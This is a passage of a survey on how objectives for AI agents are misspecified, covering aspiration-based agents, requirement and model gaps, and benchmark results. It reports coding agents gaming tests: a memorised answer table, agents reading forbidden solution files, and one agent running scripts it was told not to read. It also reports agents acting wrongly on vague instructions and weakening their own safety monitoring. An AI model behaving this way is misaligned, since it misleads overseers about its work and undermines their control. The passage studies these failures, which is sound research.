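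In tests on five public sets of tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and science questions, Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. They could predict where a cap on N would help by checking whether the highest-scoring answers in half the data were worse than average, and they then tested the cap on the other half. These results support DeepMind's objection to limiting optimisation everywhere and suggest applying limits only where the proxy fails. But the check requires examples with known correct answers, so it can't detect harms that nobody has thought to measure. It also doesn't show what happens at values of N larger than those tested.

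### Targets instead of maxima

A principal can also give the agent a target instead of asking it to maximise a quantity. A minimum such as "at least 100 deliveries" doesn't rule out maximising, because an agent that makes as many deliveries as possible also satisfies it. Aspiration-based agents instead aim for an exact expected total. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) applies this idea to several quantities at once.

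For a single quantity, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state, and it can meet any target between them. Suppose a robot should collect 30 parcels on average. The road to the warehouse is open two days out of three, and the robot can load either 30 or 60 parcels there. Before it sets out, its possible averages run from 20 to 40, and the target is halfway. If the road is open, the range becomes 30 to 60, so the robot again aims for the midpoint, 45, by loading 30 or 60 parcels with equal probability. Two thirds of 45 is 30, so it meets the target.

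However, an agent can also reach an average by mixing extremes. If the delivery robot's target is 8, it can take the slow route every time, or it can take the fast route 80% of the time and stay in the depot otherwise, which breaks something on 3.2% of trips. Similarly, an agent asked to restore the global average temperature to an earlier level could choose at random between causing an ice age and runaway warming.

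Supporters of the approach reply that usually only a few policies achieve the maximum, while a great many meet a moderate target, so an agent with a moderate target can choose among those that meet it by other criteria. It could prefer policies whose results vary little, which rules out the gamble with the climate, or policies that change the world little. The second criterion needs a baseline and a measure of change, just as an impact penalty does. If the principal sets the target close to the most the agent can achieve, the agent has little choice left and must act almost like a maximiser.

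## Objectives given to AI agents as instructions, tests and learned rewards

The AI agents that now write code, run servers and book travel are built on language models. Their objectives come from several sources, and nobody writes a utility function over outcomes for these agents. During training, developers adjust the model to score well with learned reward models and automatic checks. Some developers also publish a document of principles for the model to follow. The user then adds an instruction, such as "book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon".

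| Source of the objective | Outcomes | Model of the world | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Answers to a prompt | The judges' guess at what each answer would lead to | Predicted human approval |
| Automatic checks | Finished programs or answers | The test inputs and the test machine | Share of checks passed |
| Document of principles | Any behaviour the text covers | The reader's understanding of the situation | None |
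| User's instruction | Any result that might fit the words | The agent's own picture of the files, tools and people involved | None, or at most "done" and "not done" |

A reward model learned from people's judgements doesn't define the value of anything the judges couldn't see, such as whether the agent really booked a flight it reported as booked. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) adds that developers train a model in several stages, each with its own objective and a penalty for moving far from the previous stage. The finished model reflects a mixture of partly conflicting objectives, and nobody can extract a single function from it.

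Automatic checks come closest to a utility function. A unit test runs one piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. But all programs that pass every test get the same top score, even if one of them also deletes the user's files.

Written principles rarely specify how to weigh one against another. For example, "be honest" and "be kind" both apply to giving a friend feedback on their bad novel, but they leave open how blunt to be. Developers can ask a second model which of two answers follows the principles better and use its choices to train a reward for the agent. The learned reward then includes the second model's interpretation of the principles.

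*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides what an instruction should convey into a goal, the context needed to reach it, and constraints on how the agent may do so. Users often leave some of this out and seldom state trade-offs. Even the flight-booking players who could see their own scoring weights didn't state the exact trade-offs.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

An agent can satisfy a written objective and still fail its user in two different ways, which Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) separate in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. In their account of software development, an agent revises a program P until an evaluator E, such as a test suite, accepts it:

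E(P, R, M) = pass

The written requirements, R, stand in for what people intend, and the difference between the two is the requirement gap. A model of the environment, M, stands in for the real world, and the difference between them is the model gap.

One example of the requirement gap involves a load balancer for neural networks that divide their work among many parts called experts. The balancer decides how much work each expert gets. An optimiser improved the written balance score by sending no work to some experts. A more realistic test environment would not have helped, because the rule that every expert should receive work was missing from the requirement.

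To illustrate the model gap, suppose an agent has to make a program faster and removes the locks that stop two parts of the program from changing the same data at once. The faster program passes its tests because the test workload never makes the two parts collide. Even if the requirement already demands correct data, the developer still needs a workload that triggers the collision.

A test suite can also miss violations of the written requirement under conditions that the model includes. A formal proof can rule out such violations, but it can't show that the requirement or the model is right. More reviewers don't help much either if they all work from the same documents.

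Both gaps can close when the task is small enough. If people care only about an 8-bit adder's output, and not its speed or power use, a designer can specify that output exactly as (x + y) mod 256 and check all 65,536 pairs of inputs. For systems in an open and changing world, Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify either gap as closed. People can judge a case more easily than they can state the rule behind it, and some of their wishes form only when they see the program work. For example, someone may realise only after an agent pays out a large refund that such refunds need human approval. Describing the world more fully doesn't settle whether the model matches it, because the fuller description is also a model.

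### Whether misspecification is unavoidable

Maier and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about general-purpose AI systems. They first set aside three errors that occur even when the objective is exactly right. Suppose the objective is to minimise late arrivals, and the best conceivable booking policy has 5 per 100 trips:

| Policy | Late arrivals per 100 trips | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Best conceivable | 5 | |
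| Best that the network can represent | 6 | Approximation: 1 |
| Best fit to the training data | 9 | Estimation: 3 |
| The one that training produced | 10 | Optimisation: 1 |

Larger networks, more data and longer training can reduce these errors. Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as at least zero, but the last can be negative, because the policy that fits the training data best may do worse on real trips than one whose training stopped early.

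Misspecification is a separate error. If the traveller also cares about the fare, an agent that arrives late on only 5 of every 100 trips still has the wrong objective, and better training won't correct it.

Maier and colleagues call misspecification inevitable for several reasons. Training needs an explicit function, but people's preferences are vague, depend on context and don't settle many unusual cases. A reward model learned from human judgements also has the three training errors, so it doesn't match those preferences exactly. People also disagree about what counts as truthful or ethical, and even one person's choices tend to violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

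This is a good argument that no one will write an exact objective for a general-purpose assistant, but it doesn't cover narrow tasks such as the adder. The paper also defines misspecification as a mismatch with the developer's true goal function, yet says that such a function rarely exists for even one person. Where it doesn't exist, the definition doesn't apply. A designer can still respect the comparisons that the principal does make by treating them as a partial order.

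An inexact objective need not be harmful. In the content example, doubling the weight on revenue reduced true utility only from 20 to 18.9. Maier and colleagues argue that the harm will be serious, relying on mathematical results about extreme values. For particular families of probability distributions, these results show that further optimisation eventually makes things worse if very large errors in the proxy are common enough relative to very large values of the true goal. Nobody can measure the relevant extremes for a general-purpose system, and they conclude that the bad case is a plausible default and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. But not knowing how common extreme errors are is no evidence that they are common, so the harm from inexact objectives needs to be measured. Gui and colleagues, who could check the answers in their tests, found that choosing from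 more answers backfired only in code generation.

### Reward hacking in coding agents

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents received a written specification and tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features without adding any requirements.

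The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but scored much lower on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, although program size alone predicts the gap only loosely.

One task was to build a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions. During one run, OpenAI's agent Codex produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored results. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure that managed the run kept the table because it compared candidates by their scores on the visible tests.

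Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two scores a reward hacking gap, but deliberate exploits like this were rare. Far more often, features worked separately but failed in combination, which can also happen when an honest programmer lacks skill. The gap therefore measures how much the tests overstate a program's quality, and is a weaker measure of how often agents cheat. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9 but raised it on the compiler by 25.

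Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured one kind of shortcut directly. They put a folder containing the solution and the final tests within the agent's reach in 89 terminal tasks, and a monitor recorded any access to those files. The agents worked under five conditions, and the table gives the share of runs in which each one opened the files:

| Added instruction | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
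|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 31% | 34% | 45% | 48% |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 12% | 17% | 16% | 25% | 60% |
| Don't exploit an information leak | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% | 52% |
| Don't access solution or test files | 0% | 1% | 0% | 3% | 7% |
| Don't read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 16% |

Roth and colleagues consider the second row the most realistic, because a designer can ask an agent not to cheat but seldom knows in advance which shortcut it will find. The true hacking rates could be higher, since the monitor covers only the planted files.

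The first row is harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents shouldn't explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for. Reading the tests is normal in ordinary software work, so some of these runs may reflect a reasonable guess about what the user would allow. In one of them, Claude Opus 5 disclosed in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

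That excuse doesn't apply to the lower rows. In one run, GLM-5.2 had instructions not to read the folder's contents. It ran the scripts inside, and its reasoning afterwards distinguished reading them from running them.

Rates of reward hacking also depend heavily on the kind of shortcut. Roth and colleagues gave every agent except Gemini two other reward-hacking benchmarks. The four agents hacked at most 2% of the tasks on EvilGenie but 78–100% on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and an agent can pass only by writing a special case for them.

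### Responses to incomplete instructions

An agent that receives a vague request can ask about it, proceed on a stated assumption, or fail to notice that the request is vague. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' answers into these three categories. When an agent can change files or servers, it also matters whether a wrong guess does damage.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* on 69 kinds of routine server and software maintenance, such as deleting old branches of a project. They based each task on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. The 32 wordings of each task varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target and how far a mistake could spread. The agents worked without asking for confirmation of each step, and a program compared the system before and after.

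Across five combinations of model and software, the agents acted in roughly half to five sixths of all runs. They changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 27–46% of all runs, or 56–68% of the runs in which they acted.

How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When the instruction named a unique target, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 68% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one" when several objects were old, that fell to 9%. The possible damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect shared or live systems.

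The share of runs in which the agent asked a question ranged from 2% to 45% across the five combinations. The harness, the software that supplies the model with information and carries out its actions, accounts for much of this range, as does the model. With OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini, the share was 32% in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in another. Two of the three models that Ji and colleagues tested are small versions, so stronger models might do better.

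Huang and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. They took 48 tasks with complete instructions and made the goal, the context or a constraint either vague or missing. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs:

| What was wrong with the instruction | Finished the task | Kept the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
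| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Vague constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually failed to finish when they had no clear goal, which a user will notice. Without the constraint, they finished just as often as with it, but every finished run violated it, and a user who looked only at the result might not see anything wrong.

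The zero in the last row shows the effect of leaving out a constraint that the agent can't guess. It doesn't show that the agents were careless. In one scheduling task, the complete instruction forbids access to certain protected information. The incomplete version omits this ban, but the evaluator still enforces it, so an agent may have had no way to know that the access was forbidden.

Questions would have helped mainly when the goal was missing. Agents asked in about 27% of runs with incomplete requests in one harness and in 9–11% in the other three. Their questions went unanswered, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer by substituting the agent's results on the complete version of the task. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraint was missing. An agent can tell when it lacks a goal, but the request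 looks complete without the constraint. An agent that weighs the value of asking has the same difficulty, because it sees no reason to ask about a limit it has never considered.

Developers can train agents to ask clarifying questions more often. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 86% of vague instructions. On a mix of vague and complete instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time.

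Even a stated constraint can lose its effect during a long task. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as tasks went on, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour aligned for longer. Agents can also read too much into an instruction. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

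### How much a model can fill in

Specification may be easier than all this suggests, because language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing and can already predict much of what people want. A booking agent, for example, doesn't need to be told that the traveller wants to land in the right city. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, Claude predicted 65% of people's choices without any information about them. An instruction then has to convey only what the model can't predict, so the principal would have to supply less of the information that, according to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a safe proxy must contain.

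Some of the measured rates support this. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, a short warning about an unnamed information leak reduced the share of runs in which agents accessed the planted files from 23–45% to 2–6% for four of the five agents. The warning didn't mention solutions, tests or a folder, so the agents worked out for themselves what it covered. A utility function would have needed a definition of every forbidden file. Zhao and colleagues also found that stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores.

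But the same four agents opened the files far more often without that warning. They could recognise the shortcut as unwanted but often didn't act on this until asked to. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in about half of its runs even with the warning. Richard Ngo distinguishes between understanding a goal and caring about it. This distinction matters here because a model's knowledge of human preferences reduces the work of specification only if the model acts on that knowledge.

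General knowledge also can't supply facts about a particular principal. The fact that people hate losing work, for example, isn't enough to determine which of three old branches a user wants to delete. More capable models aren't necessarily better at handling such gaps. Of the five models Huang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates when instructions were complete, but they came fourth and fifth when something was vague or missing. The order stayed the same after accounting for the estimated benefit of the models' questions.

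A model can also fill gaps wrongly. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that invents a business rule and silently drops duplicate refund requests. A reviewer might approve the rule because it sounds sensible, but some customers may be owed two refunds.
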